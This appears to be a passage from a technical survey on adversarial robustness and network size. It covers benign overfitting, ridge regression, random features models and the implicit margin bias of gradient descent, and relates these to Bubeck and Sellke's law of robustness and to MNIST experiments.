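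When p exceeds n, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Their robust training error is r²‖θ‖², so it is lowest for the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest ‖θ‖. For a small enough r, no inexact fit does better, because allowing a small error on a training point raises the robust training error by an amount proportional to r, while the smaller norm lowers it only by an amount proportional to r². *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) also connects adversarial training to the minimum-norm interpolator.

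Javanmard and colleagues compute the ordinary and robust errors of adversarially trained models as the number of examples n and the number of parameters p grow at a fixed ratio. When p is larger than n, training against a moderate attack also lowers ordinary test error, because shrinking the weights reduces the effect of noise. With ten examples per parameter, this benefit disappears, and adversarial training soon raises ordinary error as the attack gets stronger. Ordinary error still shows double descent as p/n grows, but a stronger training attack moves the peak to larger p/n. For a fixed test attack, varying the training attack gives pairs of ordinary and robust error that approach the best possible pairs as n/p grows.

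### Near-optimal ordinary error, diverging robust error

The formula shows how a model can be accurate on ordinary inputs but very fragile to adversarial perturbations. The fitted weight vector may be long but point mostly in directions in which the inputs hardly vary. Such weights have little effect on ordinary predictions, but an adversary can change a prediction greatly by moving the input in those directions.

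This happens in benign overfitting. Suppose again that the inputs vary a lot along k directions and slightly along m others, and let T be the total variance along the m weak ones. In those directions, different training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, and each has a squared length of about T. To fit the noise z_i at one training point without disturbing the others, the minimum-norm interpolator adds z_i/T times the weak part of x_i to its weights. The n additions are also nearly at right angles, so together they increase the squared norm by

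$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{z_i^2}{T}\approx\frac{n\sigma^2}{T}.$$

Each weak direction has variance T/m, so on a fresh input these weights add (T/m)(nσ²/T) = nσ²/m to the ordinary squared error. This is the small term in the result of Bartlett and colleagues.

With n = 1,000, k = 10 and m = 100,000 as before, and variance 1 in each strong direction and 0.0001 in each weak one, T = 10. Using the weak directions to fit the label noise adds 0.01σ² to the ordinary error but 100σ² to ‖θ‖². An attack with r = 0.1 then adds at least r² × 100σ² = σ², the variance of the label noise. Typical inputs have length 4.5, so the attack changes them by about 2%. But along the added weights, it moves them by 0.1, which is ten times the standard deviation of fresh inputs in that direction.

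Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this holds generally. They measure ordinary and robust error against the true value ⟨θ\*, x⟩ instead of the noisy label. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, the ordinary error of the minimum-norm interpolator tends to zero as n grows, while its robust error tends to infinity for any fixed r > 0. The noise level only has to be large compared with T/n. The divergence can be slow. In one of their examples, where the noise level falls like n^(−1/4), the lower bound on ‖θ‖² grows like n^(1/4), so doubling the bound takes 16 times as much data.

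Hao and Zhang present this as disproving a conjecture that Bubeck and Sellke's work seemed to suggest, that overparameterization with benign overfitting would also help robustness. But the law of robustness predicts the large norm. A linear model has only d parameters, far fewer than nd. For inputs of length 1 spread evenly over all directions, the law requires an exact fit to have L² of at least order σ²n. The formula nσ²/T gives the same order, since T is then about 1. Adding coordinates to a linear model raises p and d together, so p remains n times smaller than nd.

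### What ridge regression can repair

A ridge penalty limits the norm directly. In the example with T = 10, suppose σ² = 0.25 and the true weights have length 1 and lie in the strong directions. The minimum-norm interpolator has an ordinary error of about 0.005 above the noise level and a squared norm of about 26, so the term r²‖θ‖² is about 0.26 at r = 0.1. Ridge regression with λ = 0.09 (with the penalty added to the average squared error) raises the error above the noise level to about 0.01 but reduces r²‖θ‖² to about 0.011, close to the true function's value of 0.01.

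Hao and Zhang nevertheless prove a tradeoff for every ridge penalty when both the variances and the true weights decline slowly from one direction to the next, a condition this example doesn't meet. Under that condition, any penalty that keeps the robust error bounded makes the ordinary error larger than the minimum-norm interpolator's by a factor that grows without limit. A robust ridge fit therefore can't converge as fast as the interpolator. But because the interpolator's ordinary error tends to zero, the theorem still allows a ridge fit whose two errors are both small.

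The divergence also requires noise. With noiseless labels, the minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of θ\* onto the span of the training inputs, so its norm can't exceed ‖θ\*‖. Hao and Zhang conclude that the interpolator is then always robust. This is true in the sense that its robust error can't diverge, but interpolating may still not be the best choice.

### Interpolation can hurt even without noise

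*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, 2021) restricts the adversary to changes that leave the true label unchanged. For a linear target, δ must therefore be orthogonal to θ\*. The true function then has zero robust error, so an estimator is no longer penalized for being close to it. In the worst-case formula, the norm of the component of θ orthogonal to θ\* replaces the full norm ‖θ‖.

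Their theorem gives the exact robust error of ridge regression for independent Gaussian coordinates as n and p grow at a fixed ratio. For noiseless data, ‖θ\*‖ = 1 and r = 0.4, an attack size that they also plot, the theorem gives these values:

| p/n | Interpolator, ordinary error | Interpolator, robust error | Best ridge fit, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.286 | 0.285 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.766 | 0.746 |
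| 5 | 0.80 | 1.054 | 0.979 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.096 | 1.000 |

Predicting zero has an error of 1 with or without an attack. At p/n = 5, the interpolator does better than that on ordinary inputs but worse under attack. Its weights have a component of length 0.2 along θ\* and one of length 0.4 perpendicular to it, which the adversary can exploit.

Ridge regression lowers the robust error here only by shrinking the weights, and it makes their direction slightly worse. Multiplying the interpolator's weights by 0.4 lowers its robust error at p/n = 5 to 0.971, a little below that of the best ridge fit. At p/n = 10, the best ridge penalty is infinite, which sets all the weights to zero. The result shows that exact fitting can be a mistake even when the labels are perfect, but in this setting the remedy is mostly to shrink the predictions toward zero.

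Shrinking can't explain the same effect in classification, where only the sign of ⟨θ, x⟩ matters. Donhauser and colleagues adversarially train logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on 1,000 noiseless examples with 8,000 coordinates. The attack is in the ℓ∞ norm with r = 0.1, and the label depends only on the first coordinate. Once the classifier is right on every attacked training example, reducing the ridge penalty much further increases both the robust and the ordinary test error. Stopping gradient descent early helps, as keeping a larger penalty does.

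They conjecture, with supporting simulations, that this happens because the penalty changes how many coordinates the classifier uses. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights, so it does the most damage to classifiers that spread their weight over many coordinates. With a small penalty, training maximizes the smallest margin over all the examples, and raising the margin of the most difficult ones takes many coordinates. With a larger penalty, training comes closer to maximizing the average margin, which takes only a few coordinates.

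Noise added by the attack does not seem to explain these results. With r = 0.1, the attack can push about 8% of the training inputs across the true boundary, but allowing only label-preserving changes during training gave similar results. Flipping some of the labels even lowered the robust error of the unpenalized classifier, because it made a perfect fit impossible. A well-chosen ridge penalty still worked better than flipping labels.

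Donhauser and colleagues also trained shallow networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons to distinguish the digits 1 and 3 in a cleaned version of MNIST. Early stopping improved robust accuracy by at most about five percentage points over training to convergence. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to linear models. However, the labels may still contain some noise, and the linear theory doesn't explain why a network should behave this way.

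### Separating width from dimension

The table also illustrates a problem with using linear models to study size. The interpolator's ordinary error rises with p/n because every new weight comes with a new input coordinate, which makes the problem itself harder. Hassani and Javanmard use a random features model to vary p while n and d stay fixed. It has the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\theta_j\,s(\langle w_j,x\rangle),\qquad s(u)=\max(u,0)-\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

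The vectors w_j are random, have length 1 and stay fixed during training, so training adjusts only the p output weights θ_j. The constant in s gives it mean zero. The labels are y = ⟨β, x⟩ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², where β has length 1. The input x has d independent Gaussian coordinates. Training and test attacks have the same Euclidean radius r.

Their theorem covers the proportional limit, in which n, d and p grow to infinity at fixed ratios. In this limit, the robust test error of the adversarially trained model converges to a value that doesn't depend on the particular sample or the random first layer. This value is given by a minimax problem with five scalar unknowns, which a computer can solve quickly. In simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, the measured errors were already close to the predicted ones.

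### From random neurons to a solvable problem

The proof begins by finding the best attack. Each neuron is linear except at its kink, and an attack of fixed length pushes only a negligible share of the neurons across theirs. The network therefore acts like a linear model around a typical input, and the worst loss is approximately (|e| + rG)², where G is the length of the gradient. Hassani and Javanmard then show that G is nearly the same for almost all training inputs. The resulting formula is like the one for linear models, with G instead of ‖θ‖.

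The next step is to replace the nonlinear neurons with simpler random variables. A neuron's output s(⟨w_j, x⟩) equals half its input plus a remainder uncorrelated with the input. The network's output sums many such remainders, which depend on one another only weakly, so replacing them with independent Gaussian noise of the same variance doesn't change the limiting errors. This replacement, known as Gaussian equivalence, reduces the problem to adversarial training for a linear model with noisy Gaussian features.

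What remains still contains a large random matrix X, in a term of the form ⟨u, Xθ⟩ that one maximizes over u and minimizes over θ. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem allows one to replace this term with

$$\|\theta\|\,\langle g,u\rangle+\|u\|\,\langle h,\theta\rangle,$$

where g and h are two random Gaussian vectors. Under convexity conditions, the new problem has the same limiting value. It depends on the long vectors mostly through their lengths and a few inner products, which is why a handful of scalar unknowns are enough.

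The intermediate formulas show what extra neurons could do. Let v = ½Σθ_j w_j be the linear part of the network. Then, in the limit,

$$E=\sigma^2+\|v-\beta\|^2+0.091\,\|\theta\|^2,\qquad G^2\approx\|v\|^2+\tfrac14\|\theta\|^2.$$

The nonlinear remainders add 0.091‖θ‖² to the ordinary error E and nearly three times as much to the squared slope G². A wide network could keep both additions small. With p = 100d, output weights with ‖θ‖² of about 0.04 can make v equal to β, and they add less than 0.004 to E and about 0.01 to G². With p = 2d, making v equal to β requires ‖θ‖² of about 4, which doubles G². A wider network can therefore represent a more robust function, so any harm from width must come from the weights that training produces from a limited sample.

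### The curves

Without an adversary, Hassani and Javanmard's curves show the usual double descent, with the lowest test error at infinite width.

Under attack, however, with three examples per input dimension and no label noise, the robust test error at radii up to 0.5 is lowest at a finite width somewhat above p = n and rises as the network grows beyond that. With σ² = 0.5, the same happens for radii up to 0.05. The peak of the curve also moves past p = n, and moves further as r increases.

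More data per dimension makes the best width smaller relative to n. At r = 0.1, robust error is lowest at p < n in some of the plotted cases with at least ten examples per dimension. With 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, robust error can rise with p/n over the whole plotted range. This is plausible because a linear target needs only a moderate multiple of d neurons, and when n = 1,000d, a network with p = n/10 already has 100d neurons.

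For r ≥ 1 in the plotted settings, the robust error of the adversarially trained model first rises with width and then falls, but at every width shown it stays above 1 + σ², the error of predicting zero.

### How large the attack is

Most of that last result comes from the size of the attack. The target depends only on ⟨β, x⟩, which has a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary with r = 1 can change it by a full standard deviation while the label stays the same. This attack changes the input by only about 10% of its length, which is about √d, or 10 for d = 100.

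The linear formula shows how little a learner could gain here even with unlimited data. No linear predictor beats zero once

$$r\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}},$$

which is 1.25 without noise and 1.02 with σ² = 0.5. At r = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the best linear predictor improves on zero by less than 0.001. Without noise it reaches 0.90 instead of 1, so in that case adversarial training does miss an available improvement. The results for smaller attacks are better evidence that width can hurt, because a good robust predictor exists there. An attack restricted to label-preserving changes, as in Donhauser and colleagues' work, would be a fairer test for large r.

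The scale also explains why these curves are compatible with the law of robustness. For inputs of length 1, the law gives a Lipschitz constant of order √(nd/p). Rescaling inputs from length √d to length 1 shrinks an attack of size r to r/√d, so the attack can change the output by about r√(n/p). When p is of order n, this change is already of order r. Hassani and Javanmard point out that resisting attacks of this size therefore doesn't require nd parameters.

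### Other norms, classifiers and images

In classification, the effect of size is less clear. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, derive exact errors for linear classifiers under general ℓq attacks. They separate attacks that preserve the target's score from those that may change it. For a linear target, an attack of the first kind succeeds only through the part of the learned weights that doesn't line up with the true ones. With independent coordinates of variance 1 and an ℓ2 attack, the share of inputs whose predicted class such an attack can change is

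$$2\Phi\big(r\sqrt{1-m^2}\big)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and m is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. With m = 0.9 and r = 0.1, this is 3.5%. If d = 784 and both vectors spread their weight over many coordinates, an ℓ∞ attack with the same r can change the class of about 67% of inputs.

The formula no longer depends on the length of the weights, so extra parameters can help if they improve the direction. Vilucchio and colleagues also analyse adversarially trained classifiers that take as input p features computed from d hidden variables. They find that more features can reduce the overall robust error but make the classifier more vulnerable to label-preserving attacks on some inputs. Whether a larger model helps depends on which error one measures and on the ratios of n, d and p, and some trends reverse when p becomes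 extremely large. The harm that Hassani and Javanmard found in regression therefore does not occur in all models, even among those with exact solutions.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, trained random features classifiers on three datasets of small greyscale images (clothes, Japanese characters and handwritten digits). In contrast to the regression curves, more features consistently made the classifiers more robust, except for one type trained with squared loss. The experiments used ordinary rather than adversarial training, on classification tasks with a target that is surely not linear. They therefore don't test Hassani and Javanmard's theorem, but they are a good reason not to apply its curves to image classifiers.

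All of these random features models keep the first layer fixed at its initial values. The closest theory for networks that train every layer covers the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is so wide that each weight barely moves and the output is almost linear in the weights. Hao and Zhang extend their result to two-layer networks in this regime, where the ordinary error again vanishes and the robust error diverges. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for deeper networks with a fixed input dimension and noisy labels. If training continues until the fit is exact, the robust error is at least of order log(nr^d) once nr^d is large, whereas stopping at the right time achieves the best possible rate.

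In this regime, fitting noise still does harm when the first layer is trained. But the features hardly change from their random starting values, and these theorems compare exact fits with early stopping, not one width with another. Hou and colleagues leave networks that learn new features to future work. Hassani and Javanmard's finding of a finite best width is therefore limited to frozen random features, a linear target and squared loss.

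## Which fitting solution training finds

A network that also trains its first layer can usually fit the same data in many ways, and some of these fits are much more robust than others. Parameter counts can show that a robust network of a given size exists, but not which solution gradient descent reaches. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some fitting solutions rather than others, even though nothing in the loss favors them.

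### The bias towards large margins

Classifiers often train on the exponential loss, e^(−yf(x)), or the similar logistic loss. Both get closer to zero as yf(x) grows but never reach it. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the weights, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. Meanwhile, the points with the smallest yf(x) come to dominate the loss. A point with yf(x) = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much exponential loss as one with yf(x) = 20, so lowering the loss further depends mostly on raising the lowest values.

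Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, use a theorem of Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) that makes this precise. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For two-layer ReLU networks, that power is c². Suppose gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings the loss low enough that every training point is on the right side. The direction of the parameter vector θ then converges to that of a stationary point of

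$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i.$$

This problem is to find the shortest parameter vector that gives every training point a margin yf(x) of at least 1. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum.

For a linear classifier, the margin divided by the length of the weight vector is the distance to the decision boundary, so maximizing this ratio maximizes robustness to ℓ2 attacks on the training points. In a network with several layers, ‖θ‖ measures the size of the parameters rather than the slope of the function, so a large margin relative to ‖θ‖ does not guarantee a large distance to the boundary.

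Practical optimizers may have a different bias. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, for any algorithm, if the loss tends to zero and the parameters line up with the negative gradient, then any limiting direction with a positive margin is a stationary point of a margin problem. But the norm that measures θ can depend on the algorithm, and the result covers only smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks. The theorems below therefore don't automatically carry over to Adam.

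Even where the margin bias favours the most robust solution, training can approach it slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1, for which the most robust boundary is at 0. They prove that, for almost every starting point, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only at the rate 1/ln(t) after t steps of gradient descent, so halving the remaining distance means squaring t. They call this prohibitively slow, but the remaining distance may already be small. If the constant in the rate and the step size are both 1, the boundary is about 0.07 from 0 after a million steps, and the network withstands perturbations up to 93% as large as the most robust boundary would.

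### Many clusters and two averages

The larger problem is that training can be biased toward a fragile solution. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs that form k clusters. Each cluster has one label and a centre of length √d, and its points are the centre plus Gaussian noise. The centres are nearly orthogonal, so they are far apart.

For example, suppose d = 10,000 and there are 100 clusters, half of them positive, whose centres have length 100 and are exactly at right angles to each other. Any two centres are then about 141 apart, so no classifier can withstand, at every centre, all changes of length greater than about 71. Ignoring the noise around the centres, we can compare two networks that both give the right output, +1 or −1, at every centre.

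The first network has one neuron per cluster. Neuron j computes ReLU(2⟨μ_j, x⟩/d − 1), where μ_j is the centre of cluster j, and the network adds or subtracts the result according to the cluster's label. At each centre, only that cluster's neuron is active. Moving the input a distance of less than 50 from a centre cannot bring the output to zero.

The second network has only two neurons. One points along the sum of all the positive centres and the other along the sum of all the negative ones:

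$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac1d\sum_{j\in +}\langle\mu_j,x\rangle\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tfrac1d\sum_{j\in -}\langle\mu_j,x\rangle\Big).$$

An adversary who starts at a positive centre can move the input by 1 against each of the 50 positive directions and by 1 along each of the 50 negative ones. The first neuron's output then falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second neuron's output rises from 0 to 0.5, so f drops to zero. The total change has length √100 = 10. In general, the required length is √(d/k), so the network becomes more fragile as the number of clusters grows.

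The margin problem favours the averaging network over the robust network, which has one neuron per cluster. If each neuron splits its size evenly between its two layers, ½‖θ‖² is about 0.14 for the averaging network and 100 for the robust one. One neuron that covers 50 clusters needs far less weight than 50 separate neurons. The robust network also needs a bias term in each neuron to keep it inactive on the other clusters, and these bias terms add to its norm. This comparison doesn't prove that training finds the averaging network, because training need only reach a stationary point of the margin problem.

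Frei and colleagues prove that every stationary point has the same weakness. The first-order conditions make each neuron's weight vector a combination of the training inputs on which the neuron is active. They show that all the clusters enter these combinations with total weights of the same order, so the output is sensitive to all k directions at once. If each class has at least a constant share of the clusters, a change of order √(d/k) flips the prediction on nearly every fresh input. Up to sign, the same change works for every input and every network that gradient flow can converge to. Yet there is a network with k neurons that withstands changes of √d/8.

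These networks also have low ordinary test error once n is at least k·ln²(d), or about 8,500 in the example. Neither result depends on the network's width. The robust network has only about kd parameters, and any wider network could also represent it, so adding parameters doesn't remove the problem. The data don't cause the problem either, because if each cluster is compact, copying the label of the nearest training point is both accurate and robust.

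In the earlier result of Vardi and colleagues, each training point plays the role of a cluster. The result shows fragility only at the training points and mostly needs n to be smaller than d. Frei and colleagues cover fresh inputs and much larger training sets, but their proof also has demanding conditions. With 100 clusters and noise of variance 1 in each coordinate, it requires more than eight billion dimensions.

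### Averaging after a finite time

The results so far describe gradient flow in the limit of infinite training time. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) follow gradient descent from a small random start, training the first layer and keeping the second fixed. After a limited number of steps, every positive neuron points approximately along the sum of the positive centres, and every negative neuron along the sum of the negative ones. The network classifies fresh inputs almost perfectly, but an attack of order √(d/k) reduces its accuracy to almost zero.

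The theorem requires d to be at least of order k^10 and n at least of order k^7. For ten clusters, that is around ten billion dimensions and ten million examples, ignoring constants. Li, Pan and colleagues also observed the averaging at much smaller sizes, in a simulation with ten clusters, d = 3,072 and n = 1,000. In a test on CIFAR-10, they merged the ten classes into two groups of five and found that the new layers averaged the classes within each group. This result is harder to interpret because the new layers sat on top of a network already trained on CIFAR-10. It shows that the new layers averaged existing features, but not how a whole network learns its features.

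### When training keeps the clusters apart

The bias can also lead to robustness if one changes the network. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU with a power of it. For an input x of length 1, a neuron with weight vector w then contributes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w,x\rangle)\,\cos(w,x)^{s-1},$$

where s = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU and cos(w, x) is the cosine of the angle between w and x. The extra factor penalizes neurons that point between clusters. With 50 positive clusters, the average direction has a cosine of only 0.14 with each centre. For s = 3, a neuron along the average therefore contributes just 2% of what the ReLU would.

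In the margin problem, which solution has the smaller norm changes once the power s exceeds 2. For k clusters with centres of length 1, equally divided between the classes, two averaging neurons require ½‖θ‖² = 2(k/2)^(s/2), while one neuron per cluster requires k. With 100 clusters, one neuron per cluster therefore requires 100, and averaging requires 14 for s = 1, 100 for s = 2 and 707 for s = 3.

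Min and Vidal prove that, when s is at least 2, a classifier with one neuron along each centre withstands attacks of almost half the distance between centres. Spreading an attack over many clusters no longer helps, because the squares of the many small changes add up to only the square of the attack's length. They conjecture that training reaches this classifier when s is at least 3, and support this with simulations and a partial analysis. If s is too large, the neurons hardly respond to anything and training stalls. For s = 1, they conjectured that training finds the averages, and the theorem of Li, Pan and colleagues confirms this for a fixed second layer.

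Training on more detailed labels can also produce a robust classifier. Li, Pan and colleagues train a network to predict which cluster an input belongs to, then get a two-class prediction by summing its probabilities over the positive clusters and over the negative clusters. With these labels, gradient descent aligns each neuron with one cluster centre, and the two-class prediction withstands attacks of order √d, the best possible order.

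The labels alone don't guarantee this outcome. Li, Pan and colleagues also construct a network that predicts the clusters with almost no loss but is as fragile as the averages, because it adds the sum of its class's centres to every weight vector. Gradient descent avoids this solution, so here its bias helps robustness. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on all ten classes were more robust on a two-class task than networks trained only on the two merged classes. This agrees with the theory, although the extra label information could help for other reasons too.

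### A simple classifier plus memorized training points

Ordinary training never sees an attack, so its fragility may not be surprising. Adversarial training does see attacks, but only on the training points. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a solution that satisfies it without being robust elsewhere. Start with a classifier g that is accurate on ordinary inputs but fragile, and let

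$$f(x)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within distance } r \text{ of a training point } x_i,\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the classes are more than 2r apart, a fresh input within distance r of a training point has the same label as that point. So f has zero robust training error and is at least as accurate as g on ordinary inputs. Under attack, f is as fragile as g on fresh inputs far from every training point, which in high dimensions usually includes nearly all fresh inputs. The construction resembles Prach and Lampert's lookup table, but works for any accurate and fragile g.

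The memorized part adds only about nd parameters to those of g, up to logarithmic factors (nd is about 154 million for CIFAR-10). Li and Li contrast this with the exponential number that a robust classifier can require in the worst case, and suggest that the difference may lead adversarial training to memorize. But training doesn't necessarily find the solution with fewer parameters.

They therefore analyze the training process in their second result. Each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal, a fixed direction with strength α and the same sign as the label, and the others contain Gaussian noise at right angles to the signal. The network applies the same filters to every patch, raises the outputs to a power q, and adds them up. During training, the adversary may only weaken the signal, but it can remove nearly all of it (at least 99% when each patch has 10,000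 coordinates).

The filters first learn the signal, until the network classifies ordinary inputs correctly. Training on attacked examples then barely strengthens the signal in the filters. If q = 3, an attack that reduces the signal to 1% reduces its contribution to the output to about one millionth. The noise patches still differ from example to example, and the adversary does not change them, so the network starts to recognize each training example by its noise and eventually classifies every attacked training example correctly. A new attacked input has almost no signal left, and its noise is unfamiliar. Li and Li prove that the robust test error ends up at about one half or more, while the ordinary test error and the robust training error both tend to zero.

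A lack of parameters can't explain this failure. A single filter along the signal direction would be perfectly robust against these attacks, because the noise has no component in that direction and the remaining 1% of the signal still has the right sign. So the two halves of Li and Li's paper give different explanations for poor robustness. One is that a robust classifier may need too many parameters, and the other is that training doesn't find a robust classifier even when a very simple one exists.

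Li and Li's simulation is weaker evidence than the proof. The network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training examples, and on new examples it reached 98.5% ordinary accuracy but only 17.5% robust accuracy. However, the signal strength and the attack radius were both set to 10, which lets the adversary erase the signal completely. Inputs from the two classes then look the same, so no classifier could have been robust.

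### Flipped labels and a strong common signal

Adversarial training can also fit every training point and generalize robustly. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove this for linear classifiers when a small share of the labels is wrong. Each input is yμ plus noise of about unit size in each coordinate, where y is the correct label and μ is a fixed signal vector. The dimension d must be large compared with n² and n‖μ‖², where n is the number of training points.

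The first step of their training shows how this can work. Starting from weights of zero, it points along the sum of y_i x_i over the training examples. With d = 100,000, ‖μ‖ = 32, and 50 examples, five of them with flipped labels, the signal adds up to 40μ because the flipped examples cancel five of the others. Each example also contributes its own noise, which is nearly at right angles to the noise in the other examples and long enough to put even a flipped example on the side of its wrong label. All 50 examples end up on their labels' side of the boundary, more than 15 away from it. A fresh, correctly labeled input is also on its label's side, about 16 from the boundary on average, give or take 1, so an ℓ2 attack of length 10 hardly ever succeeds.

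As training continues, the robust test error approaches the share of wrong labels if ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4) but not faster than √d, and the ℓ2 radius stays below a suitable constant. Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 50 examples and 10% wrong labels, and the training error was zero every time. As d grew, the robust test error fell towards 10% when ‖μ‖ was d^0.3 or d^0.4, but eventually rose when ‖μ‖ was d^0.2.

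Adversarial training adds little for ℓ2 attacks. An ℓ2 attack of radius r lowers every margin by r‖θ‖, so the linear classifier with the largest margin under attack also has the largest ordinary margin. Attacks in other norms can change which classifier has the largest margin. For norms such as ℓ∞, the radius must also shrink as d grows.

This doesn't contradict Hao and Zhang's finding that robust error diverges in linear regression. That divergence came from the length of the weights, whereas only their direction matters in classification. Here the signal is also strong enough to outweigh the effect of an attack along the fitted noise.

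### How much of the signal an attack leaves

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, April 2026) extended such guarantees to a simplified vision transformer. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weight each patch. The data again have one signal patch and several noise patches, but the two classes' signals are now at right angles, both with length ‖μ‖. The adversary may move every patch by up to r.

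Let R be the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the noise in a patch. If nR² is at least a constant and r is at most of order ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, adversarial training proceeds much like ordinary training. For larger r, up to a constant fraction of ‖μ‖, the attack cancels what attention would learn. All patches then keep nearly equal weight and the network acts like a linear model, which needs more steps and a larger nR². In both cases, the robust training loss becomes as small as desired and

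$$\text{robust test error}\ \le\ \exp\!\left(-C\,d\,R^2\Big(1-\frac{r}{\|\mu\|}\Big)^2\right)$$

for some constant C, where d is the number of coordinates per patch. The result requires d to be much larger than n².

Robustness is impossible once r reaches 0.71‖μ‖, although the formula suggests it is possible almost up to r = ‖μ‖. Two signals of length ‖μ‖ at right angles are 1.41‖μ‖ apart, so an adversary with r = 0.71‖μ‖ can move both to their midpoint, and every classifier then fails on at least half of the inputs. The constant fraction in the theorem must therefore be below 0.71. Zhang, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker limit, that no classifier can have a robust test error below 25% when r is at least ‖μ‖. Their synthetic experiments agreed with the condition on nR², but used at most 22 training examples, and the basic attack was only 5% of the signal's length.

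Zhang, Ding and colleagues also describe their result as benign overfitting. Their network fits the training set exactly and may pick up noise in the inputs, but every label in their data is correct. Only Chen and colleagues' theorem shows that fitting wrong labels can be harmless under attack. It requires d to be much larger than n², which keeps the training points too far apart for an adversary to reach a mislabelled one.

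The size of the attack relative to the signal is an important difference between the transformer result and Li and Li's. Both use one signal patch among noise patches, with a signal strong enough for accurate predictions on unattacked examples. In the transformer result, the attack leaves a constant share of the signal, so learning the signal still lowers the loss on attacked examples. In Li and Li's setting, the attack removes almost all of the signal, and the power q shrinks the remainder further. Li and Li chose a nonlinear network partly because linear models can generalize robustly in similar settings.

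Whether ordinary training finds a robust solution depends on the number of clusters per class. Chen and colleagues' data have one signal per class, so k = 2, and averaging within a class loses nothing. Half the distance between two orthogonal centres is √(d/2), which equals √(d/k) when k = 2. With 100 clusters, averaging reduces the distance an attack must cover by a factor of about seven.

The theorems on many clusters don't cover adversarial training. Once r exceeds √(d/k), the averaging network misclassifies nearly all of the attacked training points, so adversarial training can't end with that network. The trained network might instead learn the clusters separately, which would make it robust on new inputs, or memorize the training points one by one.

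## What trained networks show

Experiments that measure robust error on both training images and new ones can distinguish networks that failed to fit the training data robustly from those that fit it but failed to generalize. Many experiments measure robust error only on new images, so a failure to fit the training data can look like evidence about generalization.

### Network size on MNIST

Mądry and colleagues trained convolutional networks of increasing size on MNIST against ℓ∞ attacks with r = 0.3. This is close to the limit of about 0.37, beyond which no network could fit all the attacked training images. The smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units. Each later network had twice as many filters and units as the one before. Nearly all the parameters are in the fully connected layer, which has 7 × 7 × 4 × 64 ≈ 12,500 weights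 in the smallest network, so each doubling roughly quadruples the total.

Under adversarial training, the small networks predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. According to Bubeck and Sellke's reading of the published plot, robust test accuracy jumps from about 10% to about 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reaches about 95% at around 3 × 10⁶.

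A network that always predicts the same digit is right on about 10% of both training and test images. The jump is therefore mainly a drop in robust training error, since only the networks above it could fit the attacked training images. The robust training loss in the same experiment also fell as the networks grew. Because the gap between training and test accuracy under attack is small on MNIST, the experiment gives little information about how size affects that gap.

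The small networks may also have failed because of how they were trained rather than because they had too few parameters. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) describes a similar series of MNIST networks, starting at half the width of Mądry and colleagues' smallest. With a different training rule, networks of every size avoided the collapse, except that the smallest collapsed in one setting. A network can avoid collapse without being robust, but this result suggests that part of the jump at 2 × 10⁵ parameters is due to the training method.

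### Comparing the jump with the law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke compared these network sizes with the nd parameters that a smooth fit to noisy labels requires. They assumed an effective dimension d between 15 and 150 for MNIST, which has n = 60,000 training examples, so the fit would need about 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. This estimate is closer to the measured sizes than the classical rule of one parameter per training example, but it relies on several speculative steps.

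For MNIST, d is the effective dimension of the data rather than the number of pixels, 784. Published estimates of the effective dimension are slightly above 10, but Bubeck and Sellke allow for a higher value because data on a small surface can behave as if they had more dimensions. If d were 784, nd would be 47 million, about 15 times the number of parameters in the largest network they discuss.

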